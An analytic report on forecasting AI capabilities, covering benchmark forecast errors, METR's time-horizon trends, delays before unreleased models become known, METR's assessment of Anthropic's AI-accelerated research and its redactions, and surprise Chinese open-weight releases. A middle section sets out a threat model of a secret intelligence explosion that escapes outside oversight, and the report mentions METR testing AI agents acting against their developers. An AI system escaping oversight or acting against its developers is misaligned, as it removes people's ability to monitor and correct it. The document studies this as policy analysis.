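One such measure is a model's Elo rating, a chess-style score that Chatbot Arena calculates from its users' comparisons of models. The other is a general capability factor, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that best captures the differences between models. Analysts can fit the last equation to every model, not just the few record-setters, which gives them more data.

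Pimpale and colleagues tested the methods on 38 existing models, fitting each method to earlier releases and then predicting later ones. The table gives the typical error in percentage points.

| Measure of general capability | Starting from computing | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| General capability factor | 10.5 | 8.2 |

By 2025 most leading developers no longer disclosed how much computing they used for training. This did little harm to these forecasts, because the two best methods needed only release dates and public scores. However, some of the test periods were only two months long, so the errors are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year ahead would be.

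For their real forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used release dates and Elo ratings, and made separate predictions for models with simple tools and models with the best public set-up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-Bench Verified with their simple tools and 62.2% with the best public set-up. Someone who tests a rival's released model with only simple tools could therefore miss almost half of the problems it can solve.

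| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026, simple tools | Forecast for January 2026, best set-up | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | None | 1.13 |

The forecasts that assumed the best setup should be compared with the best scores. These forecasts were 6 points too high on SWE-Bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. AI Digest's respondents made almost the same errors on these two benchmarks but were much closer on RE-Bench.

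Pimpale and colleagues expected models to match human experts on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Models did so about a year earlier than the central forecast. The date was inside the interval, but an interval of almost eight years is a weak test of accuracy. The comparison is also rough, because the forecast assumed little tuning and the final score covers only five of the seven tasks.

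Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low, because they had fitted them almost entirely to models that came before reasoning models. That may explain the errors on Cybench and RE-Bench, but not the one on SWE-Bench Verified.

### When the trend changes

METR's time horizon measures an AI model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs AI models on the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

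METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gave the first estimate of the trend, finding that the time horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) recalculated the trend with more tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

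| Trend | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023, old tasks | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023, new tasks | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024, old tasks | 109 days | 10 times |
| Since 2024, new tasks | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 estimate | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

If an observer used the first rate for a year in which the November 2026 rate was correct, the forecast would be too low by a factor of 2.8. Models would reach a tenfold increase about nine months earlier than forecast.

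The observer could have avoided much of this error with public data. In March 2025 the best time horizon was about an hour. Over the next 20 months, doubling every 196 days would have raised it to about 9 hours, and doubling every four months would have raised it to 32 hours. The best public models in November 2026 reached up to 27 hours, although on a new and harder set of tasks. The four-month doubling time would have given a good forecast, but in early 2025 it was based on only about a year of data.

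Some people who noticed the faster trend expected it to end. Early in 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, but it had not slowed by late November 2026.

The time horizons are uncertain. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. At the latest rate, that interval covers more than seven months of progress. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human task times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the rate of growth is better established than the horizons.

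Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. The length of tasks that leading models could complete rose through that range in 2023 and 2024, so part of this rapid growth may have been easy to achieve. This does not explain the later growth from one hour to 27 hours.

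Forecasters can also overestimate AI if they assume a benchmark trend will hold for ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared METR's benchmark trend with OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than METR's trend suggested.

The ECI's trend changed too, rising from 6 points a year to 14 when reasoning models arrived. An observer who kept forecasting at the old rate would have been 8 points too low after a year, or almost seven months behind.

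On a single benchmark, a small error in timing can mean a large error in the predicted score. When Epoch AI introduced Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version. If scores had followed a smooth S-curve between those two results, they would have risen by about 12 points a month at the steepest point. A forecaster who was off by three months could have missed the score by 30 points.

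### How much surprise to expect without secrecy

As a rough baseline, these records suggest that good forecasters can predict many benchmark scores to within about 20 points over one year, but if they miss a change in the pace of progress, their forecasts can be seven to nine months behind by the end of that year. A surprise of that size can happen without a hidden model. Blaming secrecy requires evidence that the error was larger, or that it shrank when the developer disclosed what it had.

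AI Digest's survey provides a small test of how disclosure affects forecasts. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model it had not yet released, and said o3 had scored about 25% on FrontierMath. The previous best was 2%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast before the announcement was about 30% below the final result, and the median afterwards was about 10% above it. The survey's overall median was almost exactly right, partly because these errors cancelled out.

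On this question, people who did not know about o3 made a larger error than people who did. But different people answered before and after the announcement, and not all of the early forecasts were too low. One forecaster, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, registered forecasts on 13 December 2024, before the announcement, and was still somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks. Disclosure may also have misled people a little, since o3's best score in Epoch AI's own later tests was only 18.7%.

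Another way to look for an effect of secrecy is to compare insiders' forecasts with outsiders'. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were generally a little too optimistic. Access to unreleased models may have helped leaders, but they also have reasons to promote their companies, and habitual optimists forecast more accurately when progress is fast.

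Forecasters can change their minds when they learn what insiders know. After METR reported on Anthropic's internal progress, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, called the speed-up "very unexpected". thezvi pointed out that METR's own staff had not expected a substantial speed-up either. Lifland and colleagues were forecasting when a company would rather rely on AI systems alone for research than on the best human team working without AI. The most optimistic of them had given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029, but after the report they all thought it would probably happen in 2027. It is not yet clear whether the private evidence made their forecasts more accurate.

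The baseline also includes some effects of secrecy. One of the systems that settled the olympiad question was an unreleased OpenAI model. If the question had counted only released models, it might have been settled later, and the forecasters' error would have been smaller. Including private systems can therefore make ordinary forecasting errors look larger than they are, and secrecy look less important. Questions that outsiders settle by testing released models, as Epoch AI did for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, give a cleaner baseline.

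## How far unreleased models run ahead of public ones

In July 2025, OpenAI announced that one of its models had reached gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad, but it did not put the model on sale. Outsiders knew roughly how good the model was even though they could not use it. A developer can also keep the capability itself secret. The disclosure delay lasts until outsiders learn of the capability, which may be long before they can buy the model.

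### Documented delays since 2022

| Model | Earliest known internal date | When outsiders learned what it could do | General release | Delay in knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Pretraining ended in August 2022 | March 2023 | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 | First reports of the method in November 2023 | September 2024 | September 2024 | About 10 months |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | Unknown | July 2025 | Not by late August 2025 | Unknown |
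| Claude Mythos Preview | Staff used it from 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | None planned | 6 weeks |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | Training ended in July 2026 | 5 November 2026, in part | Not by 5 November 2026 | 3 to 4 months |

The first two delays come from *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* by Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. OpenAI finished GPT-4's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, about seven months before releasing the model. In the meantime it launched ChatGPT, which ran on an older model, so people were judging OpenAI by a system it had already surpassed. From February 2023, some of them were using GPT-4 without knowing it, because Microsoft had built it into its Bing chatbot and did not confirm this until March. Eight days after GPT-4's release, the Future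 of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4.

Some of those seven months went into further training and safety tests, so the August 2022 model was not yet the product released in March 2023. Outsiders could therefore have been at most seven months behind.

The figure for o1 has a similar problem. In November 2023 journalists reported that OpenAI had a reasoning project called Q*, and OpenAI released o1, the first model based on that work, the following September. For ten months outsiders had a codename and rumours but no scores. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how good the method was when the reports appeared, and it may have needed most of the ten months to become impressive.

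Even so, this delay probably hurt forecasters the most. Progress on the ECI sped up when reasoning models arrived, and an outsider who had seen early results might have expected the change. Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about the method, which would be another case of mirror-imaging.

Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos Preview much sooner. After a 24-hour safety review, it let staff use an early version from 24 February 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for the model, dated six weeks later on 7 April, reported a "striking leap" in benchmark scores. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the first system card Anthropic had published for a model it was not selling. Anthropic gave access to a consortium called Project Glasswing, which included Amazon Web Services, so that members could repair their software before attackers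 had a comparable model.

People were more alarmed about hacking than about secrecy. thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, called it the first model since GPT-2 that a developer had initially withheld from the public entirely, and wrote that a public release would have let anyone with a credit card obtain unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Other readers asked whether the leap was as large as it looked. They reasoned that Anthropic might have tuned the model to its own internal benchmarks, or trained it with an unusual amount of computing power, in which case progress could soon return to its earlier pace. Most of them could not test the model to find out.

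The most recent delays involve the three unreleased models in METR's assessment of Anthropic. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. The assessment also lists a 2022 model that Anthropic never released.

These cases do not show a clear trend. GPT-4's delay starts at the end of pretraining and Mythos Preview's starts when staff began to use it, so part of the apparent fall from seven months to six weeks comes from the later starting point. The list also leaves out any models that outsiders still don't know about, which would have the longest delays.

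### Estimates of the usual gap

Shlegeris tried to estimate the value of inside information by imagining a choice between a job at a leading AI company, with access to its private information, and a crystal ball showing everything he would otherwise learn over the next *n* months. He guessed he would be indifferent if *n* were about 2.5. The company employees he asked gave a similar median answer.

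He reached this figure by considering three kinds of knowledge. He considered the most valuable to be knowledge of how companies train models to behave safely, about which they publish very little, and of how far their leaders can be trusted. He ranked advance knowledge of what new models can do second, but thought insiders had little of it by 2026 because competition was forcing companies to release models soon after finishing and testing them. He put technical secrets last because open-weight models are not far behind closed ones despite having less computing power, which suggests that the leading companies' methods are not very special. He acknowledged in a footnote that distillation weakens this argument, since it lets followers nearly match a leading model without knowing the methods behind it.

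One exception is the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how best to divide computing power between a bigger model and more training data. Anthropic and OpenAI knew these laws before Google DeepMind published them. Anyone trying to predict AI progress would have found them useful.

The 2.5-month figure is Shlegeris's informed guess, and he says he is not very sure of it. He is an unusual outsider because he talks regularly to researchers at the leading companies, who sometimes tell him what look like important secrets. Someone at a foreign ministry or smaller company without such contacts would gain more from a job inside. But an employee sees only one company's secrets and has to rely on gossip about the others. The estimate also measures how useful information is for making AI safe, not how far private models are ahead, so most of the 2.5 months could reflect safety practices rather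 than capabilities.

The America First Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated that the undisclosed models of early 2026 were about two months ahead of the public frontier in capabilities. At 14 ECI points a year, models gain 2.3 points in two months and 2.9 in 2.5 months. Both gains are smaller than the five points by which Claude Fable 5.2 beat the previous record when it came out.

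In a more worried essay, *The Hidden AI Frontier* (August 2025), Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney argued that the leading models spend months inside their companies before release, that this gap could widen, and that some important systems might never be released. Their main example was the olympiad model, which OpenAI was still holding back when it launched GPT-5. They also pointed to a coding assistant that Google had trained on its own private data and reserved for its engineers.

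Acharya, Delaney and Shlegeris all expect the gap to become much larger once AI does most AI research, but Shlegeris thinks competition will shrink it first. Mythos Preview partly supports each side. Anthropic decided against a general release, as Acharya and Delaney had warned developers might, but it told outsiders about the model within six weeks. Model 2 fits Shlegeris's account less well, because it was at least three months old when the public learned of it and Anthropic had still not released it.

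Delaying a model's release can also help outsiders prepare. Acharya and Delaney suggested using the months before release as an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms could use the new model to find and fix weaknesses. Project Glasswing did much the same eight months later, but it could work only because Anthropic told its partners what the model could do.

### Why automated research could widen the gap

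The first reason is that when progress is faster, each month of delay hides more of it. At the old pace of 6 points a year on the ECI, a seven-month delay, like GPT-4's, hid about 3.5 points of progress. At 14 points a year, a three-month delay hides the same amount, and if AI-driven research doubled the pace again, six weeks would be enough. A company could therefore release its models sooner without narrowing the capability gap between its private and public models.

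Faster research also makes progress look less smooth from outside. If a company releases a model every three months, each release is 3.5 points better than the last when progress is 14 points a year, and 7 points better when it is 28. The public sees larger jumps as research speeds up, while employees who use every intermediate version see steady improvement.

Companies may also come to have less reason to release their best models. They sell these models today because they need revenue and would otherwise lose customers to rivals. But a model that can do AI research would be useful to those rivals too. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, argue that the leading company could use such a model to extend its lead, and so might cut back on outside sales. They expect companies to use a growing number of systems only internally, possibly for as long as they are in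 service. A leader could still earn money from weaker models. Shlegeris adds that a company confident of its lead would feel less pressure to release anything.

Finally, fewer people would need to know about a project if AI systems did most of the work. A large research project now involves hundreds of staff, who go home in the evening and change jobs. With AI systems, a small group of researchers could direct thousands of AI workers. The company could read everything these workers wrote, wipe their memories, and keep them off the open internet. It could also use AI to monitor its remaining staff for leaks, and split the staff into teams that each saw only part of the project.

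The extreme case of this argument is a secret intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors so quickly that they surpass human experts before anyone outside the company realises. This might take only a few months. Stix and colleagues worry that a company could gain great economic and political power this way without governments noticing.

### Objections, and how well the replies hold up

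A company that hides its best work will find it harder to raise money. Nobody knows what an intelligence explosion would cost, and simple extrapolations range from $70 million to $2 trillion. A cost between $10 billion and $100 billion would be on the scale of projects that private investors have funded before. The Gorgon gas project in Australia cost $54 billion, the Channel Tunnel cost about $21 billion in today's money, and OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025. A secretive company could also sell its services to a few very profitable customers, such as trading firms.

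However, OpenAI's investors could see how many people used ChatGPT, and the tunnel's investors could read the plans. Anthropic's experience in 2026 also supports the objection. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company's filing for its stock-market flotation warned that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. Raising money from the public led Anthropic to disclose something about its internal progress.

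While several companies have similarly capable models, one that withholds its best model loses customers to the others. Shlegeris thinks this competition would now keep OpenAI from holding back a leading model for seven months. This is a good reason to expect short delays now, but competition would not prevent long delays if one company pulled well ahead, which is when secrecy would matter most. Sceptics reply that no company is likely to get that far ahead, because cheap copies appear quickly and AI improves gradually across the industry.

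Satellite images can show data centres but not what the chips inside are doing, and companies would finish most of the construction before a sudden acceleration in AI progress began. An analyst might notice that a company had far more computing power than its customers could be using, but this would require good figures for the number of users and the computing power needed to serve each one, which companies rarely publish.

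AI researchers gossip, and Shlegeris often learns about one company from friends at another. He expects this gossip to stop in an intelligence explosion. The public might also dismiss a whistleblower's post announcing a breakthrough as hype, because it has heard so many exaggerated claims about AI. To be convincing, an employee would probably need logs of the system at work or many internal messages, and copying those is much riskier than talking.

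**Foreign spying.** Intelligence agencies would try to discover such a project, and they have had chances. In 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and learned how its researchers design models. Acharya and Delaney also describe how in July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. But a foreign agency that stole a secret would have no reason to publish it. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* warns that Chinese hackers could end up knowing more about America's best models than American security officials do. Spying would then keep the government that spied from being surprised but leave other governments exposed, since a rival with a stolen model could catch up without warning. Fear of theft also gives companies a legitimate reason to tell outsiders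 less.

The replies only partly answer the objections, and the ones about funding and competition look strongest at present. A completely secret intelligence explosion seems unlikely while companies depend on investors and have close rivals. It is easier to imagine a partly secret one, in which outsiders know that a company is speeding up but not why, or how long it can continue. METR's assessment of Anthropic describes something close to that.

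### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and examined records of benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication.

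METR's main estimate, a 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025, came from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its growth, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

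METR judged overall that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace on well-specified tasks, though a true speedup of 1.3x or 3x would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that METR's team partly disagreed about the results.

According to thezvi, someone who looked only at public models could still argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump, with no lasting change in the pace of progress. That account no longer fits once the unreleased models are included. This is direct evidence that withholding models can hide a change in the rate of progress.

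But the hidden models raised the estimated speed-up only from 1.7 to 1.9. Anthropic had already published the lower figure in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. About six weeks before METR's report, another system card had given a figure of at least 1.5. Ryan Greenblatt, a well-informed outside researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The gap between the top of his range and the published 1.7 was twice the gap between 1.7 and METR's 1.9. These numbers may not measure quite the same thing, but they suggest that Anthropic had already largely disclosed what surprised many people in November.

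Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report, tried to work out what a doubling implies. Capabilities grow because developers use more computing power and because they find better methods. If the growth in computing power stays the same, then better methods have to supply all the extra progress:

*speed-up in methods = 2 + (growth from computing power ÷ growth from methods)*

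If computing power had contributed half as much as methods, methods would have to improve 2.5 times as fast, and if the two had contributed equally, 3 times as fast. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, doubling the output with the same computing power takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra then allowed for ideas becoming harder to find and estimated that about 10 times the labour would be needed, equivalent to each researcher doing ten days' work every day.

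Anthropic's employees gave a similar answer in informal polls, estimating that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The agreement is less convincing than it seems because Cotra's calculation rests on several rough assumptions. METR also considered the polls very weak evidence, since staff had answered with little effort and one person's productivity gain does not translate directly into the company's.

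AI that speeds up researchers could help them build better AI, which would speed them up further. Bottlenecks, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments, could prevent this. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times as it learned more, and was not confident.

### What Anthropic removed, and why

Outsiders cannot check that part of the argument, because Anthropic removed it. Bot Mutiny lists the main categories of redacted evidence as important intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. METR wrote that its report does not make the evidence transparent and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

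Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he said the details were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them might have shown other developers how to go faster, which would have worsened the risks that concerned METR.

This is a reasonable case for hiding methods, and it fits Bostrom's distinction between openness about capabilities and openness about how to achieve them. A rival could learn what to work on from a description of a bottleneck. The case for hiding forecasts of future models' scores is weaker, because they would help outsiders prepare and seem to reveal much less about how to build anything. Some forecasts may contain more detail than scores, but outsiders cannot tell whether they do.

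Anthropic limited what METR could see. It refused a few requests for data and kept especially sensitive subjects out of the interviews. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities work. METR's only remedy was to disclose these limits. It acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

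### Channels that reveal internal capability

| Channel | What it can reveal | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 reports | Risks from models that a company uses internally | The reports go to a state office, and they concern risks more than scores |
| Outside assessors | Unreleased models, the pace of progress, evidence that the company would not publish itself | Whatever the company refuses to show or later removes |
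| Company risk reports | The company's own judgement of its models | Most of the evidence, and sometimes the company's doubts |
| System cards | Detailed test results for one model | Newer models, and the training methods |

SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a report every three months on the risks from models they use internally. Officials could learn this way about a model that the public has never heard of. But Anthropic announced Mythos Preview six weeks after its staff began using it, so a quarterly report might have arrived after the system card. The reports are more useful for a model like Model 2, if its developer uses it internally for a whole quarter without announcing it.

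Other laws might also apply to internal models. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union, and found that the word "deploy" could usually cover a company's own use of a model, though this interpretation is not yet an enforced duty. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, 2026) considers which facts developers should report, and weighs the benefits of disclosing each kind against the risks. Its framework covers both public documents and private reports to regulators, in which a company could include information it would not risk publishing.

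Assessors like METR see much more than the public, but only when a company invites them. Besides the work at Anthropic, METR has tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a joint report on the danger of AI agents acting against their developers. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control over the public version. A company that declined to take part would have revealed nothing, and outsiders would have had to guess why it declined.

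Risk reports give a company's own view, and METR has found problems with two of Anthropic's. The first came out on 24 February 2026, the day staff began using Mythos Preview. Anthropic's policy required such reports to cover an internal model only if the company decided the model posed significant risks beyond those of its public models, and readers later asked whether this report should have mentioned Mythos. The report's argument about automated research relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey that outsiders could not examine. In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey was small and its questions were too coarse.

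The second report, from August, had a public and a private version. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the private version as less certain. Its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

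The public sentence was accurate as a best guess, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that the threshold was some way off. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

That threshold requires that progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and that AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic announced in an amended IPO filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The public learned this about three months after the August report and five days after METR's assessment.

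## Openly published models that surprised rivals

Developers that publish their models can still surprise people, which suggests that secrecy is not the main cause of capability surprise. In January 2025, June 2026 and July 2026, Chinese companies startled American investors, officials or developers with open-weight models. The first of these companies, DeepSeek, had published most of the important facts before the shock.

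### DeepSeek's published trail

On 27 January 2025, shares in the American chipmaker Nvidia fell 17%, reducing the company's value by about $590 billion. Investors were reacting to R1, a reasoning model from DeepSeek, which had grown out of a side project at a Chinese hedge fund. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) puts the loss across American technology shares at $1 trillion and writes that hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek before.

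Specialists had heard of it, because it had been publishing models and papers for more than a year.

| Date | What DeepSeek made public | Time before the market fall |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | A paper on mathematics with the training method it later used for R1 | 11 months |
| May 2024 | V2, with weights and a design that needed much less memory | 8 months |
| 20 November 2024 | R1-Lite, a preview of its reasoning model, on a free website | 68 days |
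| 26 December 2024 | V3, with weights, a technical report and a training cost | 32 days |
| 20 January 2025 | R1, with weights and a paper | 7 days |

The method in the mathematics paper is called group relative policy optimisation. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and a program gives each answer a reward. The method then scores each answer against the rest of its group:

*advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation*

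DeepSeekMath, published in February 2024, introduced GRPO, a training method that scores a model's answers to the same question against each other. If one answer in four is right and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, the right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the right one. GRPO needed less computing power than earlier methods, which used a second large model to judge how well the first was doing. Rivals could have read about it 11 months before the market fell in January 2025.

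R1-Lite appeared ten weeks after OpenAI's o1-preview, the first reasoning model on sale. DeepSeek said its model matched o1-preview on two sets of mathematics problems and promised to publish the weights of a later version. Anyone following the company therefore knew from November that it had a working reasoning model and planned to release one openly.

### What the reported cost covered

In its V3 report, DeepSeek said that training had taken 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. That figure covers training the final model. DeepSeek stated that it excludes earlier research and experiments on the design, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the purchase price of the chips. DeepSeek later trained V3 further to produce R1, and put the cost of that additional training at $294,000 in a *Nature* paper in September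 2025.

Many people compared the $5.6 million with the entire budgets of American companies. thezvi likens this to comparing what one company spends on apples with what another spends on food. The V3 run also used only 2,048 chips, while SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, estimated a few days after the market fall that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the same generation.

V3 was still cheap to train on a fair comparison. Meta had reported about 30.8 million chip-hours for the largest version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from July 2024, which was 11 times as many as V3. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, noted this the day V3 came out and said V3 looked like the stronger model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote after the market fall that V3 should have caught people's attention a month earlier. He described it as an expected result of falling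 costs, with performance close to that of American models seven to ten months older. Amodei was writing about a competitor and with hindsight, but Karpathy commented before the market fell.

### Why the shock came late

Investors reacted 32 days after DeepSeek revealed the cost of V3, though they had learned nothing new about that cost in the meantime. If secrecy had caused the shock, they should have reacted when DeepSeek revealed the cost. By the time they reacted, DeepSeek had a larger audience. It had put R1 in a free app that showed users the model's reasoning, and by 27 January the app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store.

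Researchers learned from the R1 paper that a model could develop long chains of reasoning through trial and error on problems with checkable answers, without human examples to copy. OpenAI had kept its own method secret and hidden most of o1's reasoning from users. Investors learned that a good model could be cheap to train, and many politicians learned that a Chinese company could build one despite export controls.

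That last group had misunderstood the controls. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the American rules of October 2022, and its sale to China was legal until the United States tightened them a year later. DeepSeek's success therefore showed little about whether the stricter rules would work. In an interview that ChinaTalk translated in November 2024, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

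Inattention best explains when the shock came, and wrong beliefs about cost and chips explain much of its size. Secrecy, some of it by American companies, played a smaller part. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, so millions of people first saw a model's reasoning in a Chinese app. American companies also rarely published training costs, so few people could tell whether $5.6 million was unusual.

The market fall is also a poor measure of how badly anyone had misjudged capability. thezvi notes that DeepSeek released R1 at a low point in the American release cycle, and American companies were clearly ahead again within two weeks. He also suggests that some of the selling may have come from traders with inside knowledge of Donald Trump's policies. METR later found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models could work autonomously about as well as the best models of late 2024, so DeepSeek remained at least several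 months behind.

### GLM-5.2, June 2026

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June 2026. The former White House AI adviser David Sacks had said that month that the United States led China by six to nine months. Axios reported in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* that the model "rocked the internet" because it seemed to match Claude Opus 4.8 at using tools to carry out tasks.

Timing helped here too. *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Z.ai announced the model days after American officials had briefly disrupted some foreign users' access to Anthropic's best models. Z.ai used the launch to argue that frontier AI should not belong to only a few people or be taken away at any moment by a handful of rules.

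Government tests in July put GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall and four to seven months behind in hacking, close to Sacks's estimate. But NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* quotes a technology executive who said of the same results that what had taken ten months now took four, and that soon there would be no gap. He was comparing the top of UK AISI's old range (six to ten months) with the bottom of its new one (four to seven). The midpoint fell less, from 8 to 5.5 months.

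### Kimi K3, July 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and made it available online on Thursday 16 July 2026. Within hours it led a ranking of models for building the visible parts of websites, run by Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned that early benchmarks and viral demonstrations might overstate the model's reliability. A day later, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared that the American lead was gone. By Saturday, Ryan Fedasiuk was writing that the gap was approaching "a matter of weeks", according to Shen's *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026).

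According to Tom's Hardware, Moonshot said K3 was still behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Gordon's article nevertheless listed GPT-5.6 Sol among the models that K3 had substantially outperformed, so at least one early report rated K3 more highly than Moonshot did.

Gordon writes that before K3's launch, many observers, including Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model to approach the best American ones for another six months, and that Elon Musk had suggested early 2027. Whether K3 proved them wrong depends on what "approach" means, since K3 did not match the best American model of the day. scaling01's forecast for matching Claude Mythos Preview, made just after the launch, points to early March 2027, which fits Musk's date.

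The trend in Chinese models predicted K3's capabilities better than many experts did. According to thezvi, K3's preliminary ECI score fell exactly on that trend. The business professor Ethan Mollick also thought the model was roughly where he would have expected, but predicted that people would still treat it as another DeepSeek moment.

Later tests were mixed:

- On Arena's website ranking, K3 scored 1,679 and Fable 5 scored 1,631, according to The Decoder. On the usual chess-style scale, that means users would prefer K3's work about 57% of the time.
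- On FrontierMath's hardest tier, The Decoder reports about 39% for K3 and close to 90% for some American models.
- Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) placed it second only to Fable 5 on a private test of office work, though it took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8.
- In hacking, British and American government testers found it well below the leading American models.

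The private office test shows that K3's good results did not come only from training on public questions. The mistake was to treat one skill as a measure of all of them. thezvi mentions a possible reason for K3's weakness in hacking. If Moonshot trained K3 partly on Fable 5's answers, and Fable 5 refuses hacking tasks, K3 would have had few hacking answers to copy.

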